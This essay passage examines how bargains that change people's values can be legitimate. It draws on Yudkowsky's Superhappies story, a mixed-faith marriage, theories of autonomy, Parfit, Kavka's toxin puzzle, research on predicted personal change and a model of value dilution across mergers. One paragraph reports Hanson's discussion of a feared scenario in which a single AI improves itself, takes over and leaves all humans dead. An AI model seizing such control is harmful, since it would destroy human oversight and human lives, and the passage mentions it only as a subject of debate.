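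Even a much better prediction that people would agree is not consent. A surgeon may know that nearly every patient agrees to an operation, but she still has to ask the next one. According to Yudkowsky, the Superhappies do not seem to share the human attachment to individual choice. As far as they can understand, they are giving humans a good trade, so asking each person separately would seem pointless to them.

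Leaders bind whole populations by treaty, including people who voted against those leaders. But a citizen who hates an ordinary treaty can obey it, complain about it and campaign to leave it. If the treaty changed what she valued, she would lose her wish to leave. That is a good reason to require more than a leader's signature, although requiring everyone's agreement would let one person keep pain in existence for everyone else.

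Refusal binds other people too. In the "True Ending", a few people on one ship refuse for all of humanity, and most of the inhabitants of Huygens die as a result. The Confessor also takes away the painless life that some people would have chosen, though he says that he is not really steering humanity's future, "just stepping in front of a bullet." The survivors can still choose to abolish pain later, whereas altered humans would be unlikely to want it back. That counts in favor of refusing, but it may not justify billions of deaths.

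Very young children cannot consent to anything, so their consent cannot settle the matter. The negotiator was right that they never chose pain, but its abolition would not be their choice either. The couple's children had no say in growing up with two religions, and would have had none in growing up with one. Adults have to ask what would be good for the children and what would leave them able to choose later. A clause like the one a reader suggested might preserve that choice, with pain switched off by default but available to anyone who wanted it.

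### Does an unfair deal produce bad values?

Whether a deal was fair and whether the resulting values are sound are different questions. Suppose the wife gave in to her in-laws and promised to attend Mass for a year. She went resentfully at first, argued with the priest, read a good deal, and slowly came to care about something she found there. The pressure was unfair, but it does not discredit what she found. Now suppose her husband, under no pressure and on generous terms, took a pill that made him love the Sabbath. Nobody wronged him, but some people would still doubt that the love was really his.

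Unfairness still gives the wronged party a claim to an apology, compensation or release from the deal, but release may be impossible. If someone sells a house at gunpoint, a court can cancel the sale and return the house. It cannot easily return a value to a person who no longer wants it and would see its return as another forced change. Someone who pressures another person into changing her values may therefore never be asked to undo the change. This makes consent before such an agreement more important than consent before an ordinary sale.

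### Does a value's history matter?

Philosophers discuss the doubt about the pill as a question of autonomy, or governing oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt thought that people act autonomously when they act on desires that they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. On this view, a man who lights a cigarette while wishing that the craving did not move him is not governing himself, whereas a man who loves the Sabbath governs himself when he gladly lets that love guide his Saturdays. Frankfurt thought that autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together now, however they came about.

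A thorough alteration would pass this test as easily as it passes the test of later approval, so on Frankfurt's view the altered humans would be as autonomous as anyone else.

Critics reply that manipulation can affect not only what people want but also what they want to want. If someone has tampered with the wife's desires, they may also have tampered with her approval of those desires. Asking whether she approves of that approval raises the same question again, and this could go on forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that most attempts to stop this regress add conditions about how the person came to reflect as she does. John Christman and Alfred Mele take this approach.

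In Mele's best-known pair of cases, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now want the same things and feel the same way about wanting them. If autonomy depends only on a person's present attitudes, they are equally autonomous. Mele denies that they are, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values and shape them for herself.

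Most people share his reaction, and it is hard to explain without considering how Beth came to have her new values. Frankfurt's defenders can say that the reaction comes from anger at the dean, who plainly wronged Beth, and that wronging her need not make her new values any less hers. But anger does not fully explain the reaction. If a freak electrical storm had changed Beth's brain in the same way, nobody would be to blame, but her friends would still wonder whether her new devotion to philosophy was her own.

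One reply is that all values begin outside the people who hold them. Ann did not choose her parents, her language or the teacher who first made philosophy exciting. If an outside origin makes Beth's values foreign to her, then Ann's values, and everyone else's, seem foreign in the same way. But a plausible theory of autonomy should count most adults as autonomous.

Mele can answer that the test is whether the process bypassed abilities the person already had. A baby cannot yet assess her values, so her parents do not bypass that ability when they start to shape those values. Later, she can question what they taught her. Baumann (2008) notes that Frankfurt's and Mele's accounts neglect the social side of autonomy but are compatible in principle with people being shaped by society. Mele's answer works less well for an upbringing that prevents a child from ever developing the ability to question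 it. Such an upbringing may differ from an ordinary one only in degree.

Christman asks, roughly, whether a person would have resisted the way she came to hold a value if she had paid attention to it and been able to reflect properly. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2025), he says it is unclear whether typical victims of oppression are under influences strong enough to prevent reflection altogether. If they are not, people can be under a good deal of unfair pressure and still be able to reflect. The wife could think about what was happening to her throughout her year of Mass, so her new values seem to be her own even though her in-laws bullied her.

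The theories also differ over how much consent matters. If Beth had asked for the treatment, she would have used her own judgment in deciding to change, and her new values would seem more like hers. On a view like Mele's, Akon and his neighbor on Earth could therefore end up with identical values but differ in autonomy, because Akon agreed to the alteration and his neighbor did not. On Frankfurt's view, they would be equally autonomous.

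But the objection from history may apply to only one generation. Children born after the alteration would never have had other values, so nobody would have bypassed their ability to assess their values. They would have got their values from biology and their parents, as children do now. Someone who thinks a painless, infant-eating humanity would be bad in a thousand years must therefore object to what those people value.

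### Wanting only what is left

Pressure can change values before anyone signs an agreement. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which adjust to the options people have. His model was the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and comes to believe that they are sour. The fox's desire changes without his choosing or noticing it, because it is unpleasant to want what he cannot have. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as some Stoics and Buddhists do.

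Akon may be doing the same thing. Just before he accepts, he tells the crew that the Superhappies will make humans "not all that much less than human". He adds that he has gone whole hours without pain and did not find it too bad. He might be right, but he starts to think so only when keeping pain would have terrible consequences. One test of his opinion is whether he would still hold it if the Superhappies left and promised never to return.

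An adaptive preference makes a party's consent look freer than it was. If the fiancée assumes that her fiancé's parents will never accept an observant daughter-in-law, she may stop caring about strict observance before anyone mentions it. She will then agree cheerfully, without needing to be threatened. Elster used cases like this to argue against judging social arrangements only by how well they satisfy people's wants, since a bad arrangement can reduce what people want until it satisfies them.

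Still, people often adapt well. A runner who loses a leg may take up swimming and come to love it, and it would be strange to tell her that she really prefers running. Her love of swimming began because she had lost an option, but it now depends on what swimming is like, whereas the fox's opinion of the grapes depends only on his being unable to reach them.

### The freedom to stop

Nora Ammann has tried to say what makes a change of values legitimate without judging whether the new values are good. She was writing about how AI systems might influence what people care about, and she used examples about jazz. In one, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that his friend hears something he is missing. He comes to love it after listening carefully and going to concerts for several weeks. In another, Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological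 techniques to make its members love it.

Ammann thinks the important difference is how much each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so, even if she first joined freely. A third listener, Finley, had no particular interest in jazz but became obsessed after a website's recommendation system kept showing them videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann considers Finley's change only partly legitimate.

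The couple's original agreement does well by her standard because either of them could stop at any point. The Superhappy offer does badly, even though Akon agreed to it, because nobody could halt the alteration once it began.

One commenter thought Ammann was making too much of outside influence, because people take on new values whenever they join a new social group, and usually nobody minds. The commenter then considered two simpler rules. The first was that a change is illegitimate if it comes from physical interference with the brain, such as an iron bar through the skull or heroin. But antidepressants also act on the brain, and most people do not object to them. The second was that a change caused by a drug is legitimate if the person takes the drug voluntarily. But a patient might choose to take an antidepressant without knowing that it will cause schizophrenia in her case.

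Even full knowledge and free choice may not be enough. The commenter imagined offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. He might accept one pill, since the change is small and he could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill would make him more willing to take the next. After a hundred pills he would have $100 million and be a murderer, although he could have stopped after any of them. He could sign a legal agreement beforehand to limit how many he takes, as Parfit's young Russian did with his estates. But his later self would then lose the freedom to change course, which Ammann wanted to protect.

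Another commenter objected that some good changes cannot be stopped halfway, just as crossing a hanging bridge may be sensible even if stopping in the middle would be dangerous. The commenter would accept such a change if the person would endorse it both now and after learning and thinking more. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is a single answer to what a wiser version of someone would want, or that anyone could know it in practice. She accepted that her own standard would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out of the process. She still preferred her standard because she thought giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes.

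Freedom to stop is awkward in an agreement, because each side wants to know that the other will do its part. Suppose the husband has come to love the Sabbath after five years, and his wife then decides to stay strictly observant after all. He has kept his side of the bargain and got nothing in return. He may not feel cheated, because he now loves the Sabbath, but he would have felt cheated before his values changed.

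## Sudden change, gradual change and the role of reasons

As one reader of Yudkowsky's story pointed out, people change a great deal as they grow up, and hardly anyone regrets it. If people can change that much over twenty years without harm, anyone who objects to the Superhappies changing them as much in a few weeks has to explain why doing it faster is worse.

Speed is easy to confuse with timing. Suppose the Catholic man has freely agreed to love the Sabbath and will certainly end up loving it. He can take a pill tonight, at twenty-five, or change slowly until he is fifty. If he takes the pill, he also gets twenty-five extra years of loving the Sabbath. Whether someone wants that result sooner or later will depend on whether they like it, not on how fast the change happens.

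In a fairer comparison, the change is complete by the time he turns fifty in both cases. Either he changes a little every year, or he stays the same until the night before his fiftieth birthday and then takes the pill. Anyone who still prefers the gradual version must think that something is wrong with suddenness, or that the years of gradual change do some good.

### Is suddenness bad in itself?

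Parfit's work suggests one way to argue that the speed of a change matters. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes the psychological links between earlier and later selves. A later self may remember what an earlier one did, carry out what it intended, or still have the same beliefs and desires. Parfit called a person strongly connected from one day to the next if they keep at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone ordinarily does. Overlapping chains of strong connections make a person psychologically continuous, so a woman of ninety may be continuous with the girl she was at six even if the two have little in common.

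Suppose the husband loses 3 percent of his remaining links to his twenty-five-year-old self each year. At fifty he has 0.97²⁵, or about 47 percent, of them left. He never loses much in a day, so the chain holds. If a pill removed the same 53 percent overnight, he would keep less than half, and the chain would break. His links to his younger self at fifty are equally strong in both cases, but he is continuous with that younger self only if he changed gradually.

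This is a weak argument against sudden change. A pill that left 51 percent of the links would not break the chain, and it is hard to believe that 4 percentage points matter so much. Parfit admitted that nobody can say precisely how many links are enough. He also thought connectedness more important than continuity, and at fifty the two men are equally connected to their earlier selves. Before fifty, the man who waits for the pill is more connected, because he keeps all his links until the last night. Few agreements would break half of anyone's links. A man who wakes up loving the Sabbath, for example, still has his memories, his friends and his opinions on unrelated subjects.

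Sudden changes for the better don't seem to bother people much. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge becomes generous overnight, and readers don't mind how quickly he changes. But the ghosts give him reasons to change by showing him his lonely childhood, the family of his underpaid clerk, and how little anyone will mind when he dies. If a ghost had made him generous by directly altering his mind, the clerk's family would have eaten just as well, but many readers would have found the story disturbing. People who complain that a change is sudden may often be objecting to something that usually comes with suddenness, such as the lack of any reason for the change.

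### Time to check the results

In *Fear Change*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people are right to be wary of change, because most departures from habit are mistakes or lapses of memory. Tools have improved anyway because people can test them. A fisherman who tries a new method can count his fish, and his neighbors will copy him if he catches more. Values are harder to test. Usually a whole community has to share a norm before anyone can tell how well it works, and the evidence is whether that community grows or dies out. For most of history, values changed much less than techniques did. In the last few centuries they have changed quickly, often because activists pressed for change, and Hanson can't see what would weed out the bad changes.

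Hanson concludes that change can be good when people check each step well enough to know that it makes them better, and that much more change than that is very bad. On this argument, the danger depends on how fast people change compared with how fast they can check the changes. A society that adopts ten new norms in a century and can check all ten is safer than one that adopts two and checks neither. One commenter thought Hanson had judged technology too favorably, since it too now spreads before anyone can learn its long-term effects.

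Hanson's test shows whether a culture survives and spreads, which is a poor guide to whether its values are good. The Babyeaters' practice, for example, began as a way to keep tribes within their food supply, so it would have passed the test. Someone judging an agreement would want to check whether people can live well with the new values.

Slow change makes unwanted effects easier to notice and correct because the person who is changing can still, for a while, judge the change well. Values tend to change in bundles, so a husband who is learning to love the Sabbath may notice in the second year that he has stopped caring about seeing his brother, who is free only on Saturdays. This troubles him because he still has about 94 percent of his old links. He can tell his wife, and they can invite the brother to lunch. If he had taken the pill, he might have lost his feeling for his brother on the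 same night and never missed it. The Superhappies would alter all of humanity within weeks, so if removing pain also made people care less about the sick, no unchanged person would be left to notice.

More time might also let people get used to the idea. In the "Normal Ending", many die because the news horrifies them. A longer wait could have calmed some of them but given others longer to despair.

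### Changes that nobody notices

Slow change has the opposite problem, because people may not notice it. Hanson warns that the harms of changing values may take a while to appear. In another post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he discussed the fear that AI systems with strange values will replace us. He answered that our descendants will have strange values too. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times as fast within the next century or so.

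Hanson compared this ordinary future with the one his readers feared most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and takes over. Speed was one of the few differences he found. He doubted that it could matter much whether our descendants are metal or flesh, but granted that a single AI would be less likely to respect the property of the humans it had overtaken. A commenter pointed out that all the humans die in the feared version, which seemed too important a difference to leave in the background.

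In both posts, Hanson denies that slow drift is safe just because it is familiar, even though he plays down people's fear of change in one and tells them to be afraid in the other. He also suggests that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and that progress is partly due to their ignorance. If so, people's tolerance of slow change is poor evidence that they would approve of it.

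Very slow change can also happen without anyone changing their mind, because the people who held the old values die. Suppose humanity takes five hundred years to adopt the values in the Superhappy offer, and each of twenty generations moves 5 points along a 100-point scale. Parents and children never differ much, but the first and last generations have nothing in common on the matter. The Superhappies made their offer openly, so the crew could argue about it. If the Superhappies had spent five centuries sending charming art instead, nobody would have met to discuss the change. Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes, but that helps only if somebody is looking for them.

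### What a bargain cannot buy

Speed also matters because people usually need time to come to value something, and paying them does not speed this up. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a billionaire who offers you a million dollars just for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will pay you tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink it, but you may not have yourself hypnotized or hire someone to punish you if you back out.

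In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. By that afternoon you will either have the million or not, so you will have no reason to drink something that will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, and you can't intend to do something that you are sure you will have no reason to do. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they like, because their intentions depend on their reasons for acting, and a reward for having an intention is not a reason for the act. David Gauthier disagreed. He thought a person could rationally adopt the whole plan, including the drinking, because people who can do this end up a million dollars richer in exchange for a day of illness.

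Even if Gauthier is right, a value is harder to buy than an intention, because you can't decide to find something worth caring about the way you can decide to follow a plan. Suppose the bride's father offers the groom a million dollars to love the Sabbath by Friday. The groom has an excellent reason to want to love it, but he has learned nothing about what is good in it.

Philosophers call the million dollars the wrong kind of reason. In a standard example, an evil demon will torture you unless you admire a saucer of mud. You have good reason to wish you admired the mud, and to take a pill that would make you admire it. The threat doesn't make the mud any more admirable, and philosophers can agree on that while disagreeing about whether it gives you a reason to admire the mud. Some say it gives you only a reason to get yourself to admire it. Others say it does give you a reason to admire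 it, though an unusual one.

The Superhappies give humans reasons of both kinds. Their argument that hurt children never chose to be hurt is about pain itself, and someone might stop valuing pain because of it. Their offer of better art in return for the changes doesn't show anything good about eating infants. A human who accepts the offer may want to start valuing the practice and still see nothing good in it, so the Superhappies need biotechnology as well as an agreement.

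People without biotechnology have to change their values indirectly. Pascal's advice to people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't was to start by taking holy water and having masses said. The husband can't promise to love the Sabbath, but he can promise to keep it every week and pay attention. If he comes to love the day, he may love it for the quiet and the long lunches, which are reasons of the right kind. The agreement only explains why he started keeping it. One sign that he has acquired the value is that he would keep observing the Sabbath even if his wife released him from his promise.

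### Learning to see what is good in something

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of learning aspiration. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, not just to get an easy grade. The student can't yet listen for the sake of what is good in the music, because she hears very little of it. But she senses that the music has more to offer than she can hear, and that her present reasons for listening are not the best ones. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because they stand in for a better reason that the person expects to understand later. Daniel had a reason of this kind when he kept going to concerts because he suspected that his friend heard something in jazz.

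An aspiring music lover can temporarily rely on the wrong kind of reason. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, provided she hopes to manage without the chocolate one day. A bargain between spouses can help in the same way. The husband may keep the first few Sabbaths only because he promised to, as long as he does not think the promise is the only reason to keep them.

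Callard's account also makes some large changes in values less mysterious. She thinks that becoming a parent or a music lover usually takes long work, guided by a value that the person already partly grasps. If it were a single decision, the person would have to choose between her old values and her new ones before she understood the new ones. The work can't start without some inkling of the new value. Many humans can imagine that less pain would be better, so they could aspire to want less of it, but they have no inkling of anything good in eating infants, so they could not begin to aspire to value that.

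A love of the Sabbath learned over years is better evidence that the day is worth loving than a love produced by a pill, because the pill could just as easily have made the husband love the saucer of mud. But it isn't strong evidence, because people also grow fond of things just by spending time with them. People can slowly learn to appreciate bullfighting, and a young Babyeater presumably learns to appreciate the hunt in much the same way.

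### Does the method matter morally?

Philosophers have examined these differences in debates about moral enhancement, which means making people morally better by drugs, brain stimulation or more traditional methods. Direct methods act on the brain, while indirect ones, such as moral education, work through what a person perceives and thinks. In 2015 Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer concluded that this distinction matters morally only so far as it matches the one between active methods, in which the person takes part in the change, and passive methods, in which the change happens to her. They thought passive methods could be ethical with the right safeguards, but were more likely to compromise autonomy and disrupt a person's identity.

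The two distinctions often match, but not always:

| Method | Acts on the brain directly | The person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the Sabbath attentively for years | No | Yes |
| Hidden messages in films | No | No |
| A drug that improves attention, taken while studying | Yes | Yes |
| A pill that produces love of the Sabbath overnight | Yes | Only by swallowing it |

Neil Levy's parity principle, from his book *Neuroethics* (2007), gives a way to test objections to the pill. In its more modest form, the principle holds that any reason for objecting to a change in someone's brain counts equally against a change in their surroundings, if it applies there too. Two possible objections to the pill are that other people decided what it would do and that its effects are permanent. Both also apply to childhood, since other people decide what children learn at school and many effects of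 childhood are permanent. Someone who accepts these influences on children needs a better reason to object to the pill than the fact that it acts on the brain.

Suppose the pill is safe, the husband can reverse it, and it makes him both love the Sabbath and understand what people find in it. Few people would mind if a similar pill taught him French, and he could check whether it worked by going to Paris. He has no comparable way to check a love of the Sabbath, so how he acquired it is an important part of the evidence that it is worth having. This difference between learning and taking the pill is a practical one, but it matters more for values than for skills.

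Another difference concerns his wife, who hoped he would love the Sabbath because he saw what she sees in it. Thanks to the pill he now sees it too, but the pill would have made him love the day whatever he saw. She might feel like a woman who learns that her devoted husband first fell for her because of a potion. Her complaint seems to be a moral one, since it isn't about risk or evidence, but it depends on what she wanted from him. The Superhappies, by contrast, want human suffering to end, and the method makes no difference to that.

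### How much people expect to change

People who refuse a value-changing agreement may assume that they will keep their current values. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found that people expect to change much less than they probably will. They recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television show about happiness and asked them to rate the importance of ten values, such as hedonism, success and security. They then randomly assigned each person to rate the same values either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years.

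The psychologists compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the past decade. For example, they compared the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds reported since 30. The younger people expected less change than the older people reported. The gap was smaller for older participants but still present among those over 50.

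They found similar gaps for personality (7,519 people) and preferences (7,130 people). In an experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see a band in the coming week that had been their favorite ten years ago.

The gap might partly reflect faulty memory, if older people remembered more change than had occurred. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have some, from an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. The two measurements scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no change. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own sample, present and remembered personality scored 0.51, while present and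 predicted personality scored 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but to predict too little. However, the survey used a different questionnaire on different people, and this check covered personality, not values.

Berreby also reported the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's objection that people can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of your five favorites, in food, music and so on, has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If you are as likely to care more about security in future as to care less, your best guess is that you will care the same amount. Quoidbach and colleagues found the same gap when they asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, as a person.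 That question avoids Ellenberg's objection, but the answers about the past still rely on memory.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating seniors for four months. Participants rated their personality and values at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. On average they had changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they predicted and 0.51 more than they remembered.

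They were also too optimistic. These are the results for personality in the one-year study, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Students | Change they predicted | Change in their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 78 whose ratings fell | +3.62 | −12.25 |
| 77 whose ratings rose | +7.73 | +13.07 |

Ellenberg's objection does not explain this pattern, since people who were merely unsure would have predicted no change, and even those who got worse had predicted an improvement. But some of the measured change may be noise, because people answer the same question a little differently on different days. Molouki and her colleagues used two personality questionnaires. The one that people answered more consistently over two weeks was also the only measure on which people did not clearly underestimate change. The participants were also about 22 on average, an age when people may change unusually fast.

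If these findings hold more widely, refusing an agreement preserves less than people think. A man who turns the bargain down at twenty-five will probably have different values at fifty anyway, though they may not be the ones his wife wanted. Slow change is also harder to review than it seems, because people are unlikely to watch for decline if they expect only to improve, and may see little to review if they forget how much they have changed.

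### Which changes people accept as their own

*Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) reports five studies on how people react to the thought of changing in various ways. In a talk on this research, Molouki (2015) described a sliding scale from "I will really be myself" to "I will not at all be myself". Participants thought that improving would disrupt their sense of being the same person less than getting worse or changing in an unspecified direction would. Changes that people expected and wanted also seemed less disruptive. *Personal Change and the Continuity of Identity*, an earlier paper by the same psychologists, found that the difference between good and bad changes was largest when people expected to improve.

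What changes also matters. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* that people thought they would become more different by losing widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, than by changing their preferences. By that standard, humans should mind new tastes in art much less than a new willingness to eat infants, even if both changes are equally sudden.

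These findings suggest that people object to abrupt changes partly because they neither expect nor want them. The findings don't rule out that speed matters in itself. They also support the suspicion that people are more willing to call someone the same person when they approve of how he has changed.

Most of this research studied Americans and French people, and people elsewhere may judge differently. *Being oneself through time* (Becker, Vignoles and colleagues, 2018) compared 55 cultures and found that what gives people a sense of continuity depends partly on how far their culture understands a person through social context. People's judgments could also change along with their values. Once the Superhappies had altered them, humans would presumably see the end of pain as an improvement, and they might well feel that they had been themselves all along.

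## What repeated compromise does to the original values

One reader of Yudkowsky's story wondered what would happen to the Superhappies, who were eager to cooperate, if they kept meeting species that all changed their values "in the same direction".

Suppose the Superhappies start out giving infant-eating an importance of 0 on a scale of 100, and every species they meet gives it 100. If they meet each species halfway, they will be at 50 after the first meeting, 75 after the second and 99.9 after the tenth. They may find each bargain reasonable, yet end up caring about infant-eating almost as much as the Babyeaters do. If the species they met alternated between 100 and 0, the Superhappies would move back and forth without settling near either end of the scale.

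The commenter who warned that a policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values "into oblivion" probably had something like this in mind. The warning is right only if the weight of a party's original values keeps falling and a party with little weight gets little of what it wants. Weight falls in almost any series of mergers, but how much a party loses as a result depends on the terms of the mergers.

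### How much does a smaller weight matter?

A baker who owns all of a $200,000 business may sell shares to investors until she owns a tenth of a chain worth $5 million. Investors call this dilution too, but her tenth is worth $500,000, so she is much better off.

To see when the same thing can happen with values, suppose each party starts with one unit of resources and has logarithmic utility. Doubling a party's resources then always adds the same amount of utility, so a little extra matters more to a party that has less. As before, a merged agent maximizes the weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Giving a party a little more raises that sum in proportion to the party's weight divided by what it already has. The agent therefore keeps moving resources to where they raise the sum most, until a little more would raise it equally whichever party received it. This happens when resources are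 divided in proportion to weight, so a party with three times the weight of another gets three times the resources.

Now suppose the original party merges with ten newcomers, one after another, and each brings one unit, so the pool grows to 11. If every merger splits the weight equally between the existing group and the newcomer, the original party's weight halves each time. After ten mergers its weight is 1/1024, equivalent to only about 0.011 of the 11 units.

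If weight is proportional to resources instead, the original party ends up with a weight of 1/11, and its share still equals the one unit it started with. It may gain, because merged parties can often use their resources better, as the paperclip and thumbtack makers did with their metal. If each merger makes the pooled resources 5 percent more productive, the original party's share after ten mergers is worth 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, units.

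| How the parties set weights | What each newcomer brings | Original party's weight after ten mergers | Total resources | What the original party commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half to the group, half to the newcomer | 1 unit | 1/1024 | 11 | 0.011 |
| Half to the group, half to the newcomer | As much as the whole group has | 1/1024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| By resources | 1 unit | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| By resources, with a 5 percent gain each time | 1 unit | About 1/9 | 14.8 | 1.63 |

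A party left with a weight of 1/1024 may therefore have lost almost everything or nothing. It does badly only when it gives a newcomer more weight than the newcomer's resources justify.

It is also hard to see why anyone would agree to such terms. If the weight is split equally, the original party loses nothing at the first merger, since half of two units is one unit. At the second, it and its partner would each go from one unit to a quarter of three, or 0.75, so the group would refuse unless forced. Everyone would also want to join last, because the tenth newcomer brings one unit and gets the use of five and a half. The commenter's warning is right about a party that splits the difference with everyone it meets, however small they are, but not about one whose weight reflects what it brings.

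### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The model treats values as if people could always satisfy them a little at a time. If eleven families with different ways of life, only one of which kept the Sabbath, merged their customs with equal weights, each family might keep the Sabbath every eleventh week. Together they would keep as many Sabbaths a year as the one family did when it kept the Sabbath every week. But none of them would be observant, and the family that once was would not feel that it had kept what it cared about.

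The same problem affects any value that concerns a party's own mind or culture. Akon wants to be someone who hurts when others hurt. If every member of eleven species came to value this a little, the galaxy might contain as much sympathy as before, but Akon would be much less like the person he wanted to be. The paperclip maker doesn't have this problem, because its values don't depend on who makes the paperclips or why.

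Logarithmic utility also guarantees that every party with any weight gets something. Without it, dilution can leave a party with nothing. In the earlier example with two regions of metal, the merged agent stopped making one of the products once its weight fell below a quarter. A party whose weight had fallen to 1/11 would get nothing in that example, even if it had contributed a fair share of the metal.

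The model also assumes that a party's weight depends on what it brings, but it may depend on what the party can destroy. Suppose a group with ten units meets a newcomer that has one unit and can credibly threaten to destroy five of the group's. The group would be better off accepting any deal that leaves it more than five units, so the newcomer could take nearly six of the eleven. The original party's one unit would then shrink to about half a unit in a single merger.

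Insisting on an efficient agreement wouldn't help the parties. Economists call an agreement efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if nobody could improve it for one party without making it worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies machines that act for two or more owners. He points out that a machine could ignore one owner completely and still be Pareto-optimal, as long as it did its best for the other.

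Finally, the parties may lie about what they value. In the earlier example, the humans gave relieving suffering a weight of 60 out of 100, the Superhappies gave it 100, and they compromised at 80. If the humans had claimed a weight of only 20, the halfway point would have been 60, exactly what they wanted. Critch lists dishonesty among the problems a bargaining method would have to solve. His examples include a party that exaggerates how well it could do without a deal so that the other side will concede more. In a long series of mergers, honest parties would lose influence to dishonest ones. The Superhappies might do especially badly, since one of the human crew says they are not very good at deception.

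### When each deal changes the judge

The discussion so far assumes that the original party judges every merger by its original values. In practice, after a merger, the merged party decides whether to accept the next deal.

Suppose an original party and its partner have merged into one agent with equal weights, and each has one unit. A newcomer offers a deal that would leave the original party with 0.8 units and its partner with 1.4. The original party would refuse on its own. But the merged agent judges deals by the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, which rises whenever their product rises. The deal raises the product from 1 to 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so the merged agent accepts. The original party can therefore lose from the second merger even if it was right to make the first.

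In the blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines that Gandhi is paid a million dollars for each pill that moves him 1 percent closer to murder. After sober thought, Gandhi would decide to stop at five pills, because with 95 percent of his pacifism left he could still be sure of living by it. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill has already lost 5 percent of his pacifism and cares slightly less about keeping the rest. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with losing another 5 percent, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

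Suppose each Gandhi scores taking n more pills at 10n − n². The money for each pill does the same amount of good, but each pill does more harm than the last. The best choice is then always to take five more pills, which scores 50 − 25 = 25.

| Pills taken so far | Score by the original Gandhi's values | Score of the latest five, by the Gandhi who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +25 | +25 |
| 10 | 0 | +25 |
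| 15 | −75 | +25 |
| 20 | −200 | +25 |

After twenty pills, four successive Gandhis have each made a choice that scored +25 by his own standards, and the original Gandhi would call the result a disaster. He can't find the mistake by examining the choices one at a time, because each was right by the values of the man who made it. He has to consider the whole series before he starts. If taking one pill means he will take all hundred, he should refuse the first, even though it is practically a free million dollars.

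This differs from dilution, where the party whose weight fell to about 1/9 while its holdings rose to 1.63 units could still approve of all ten mergers by its original values. Gandhi's original self could not approve of all the changes he agreed to. A party considering a series of agreements therefore needs to ask whether its present self would approve of the last one, as well as how much weight it will have by then.

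Some writers on AI have met the same difficulty in imagining how a machine might improve someone's values. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* distinguished errors that give obviously bad results after one or two rounds of change from errors that build up over thousands, as in Gandhi's case. Short trial runs would catch only the first kind, so finding the second would require long ones. Likewise, if the Jewish wife compares her values each year with the previous year's, she may find nothing alarming for thirty years. To see the overall change, she would have to compare them with the values she held on her wedding day, and by then she may not mind the difference.

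### Can a limit hold?

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit in advance to a limit. He could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could leave the things he treasures most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise no better than the alternatives.

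He illustrates this with a computer game that he plans to stop playing at midnight. When midnight comes, another ten minutes of play seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same is true at 12:10 and 12:20, and he is still playing at sunrise. To stop, he has to think of midnight as the only limit he is likely to respect, so that he is choosing between stopping now and playing all night.

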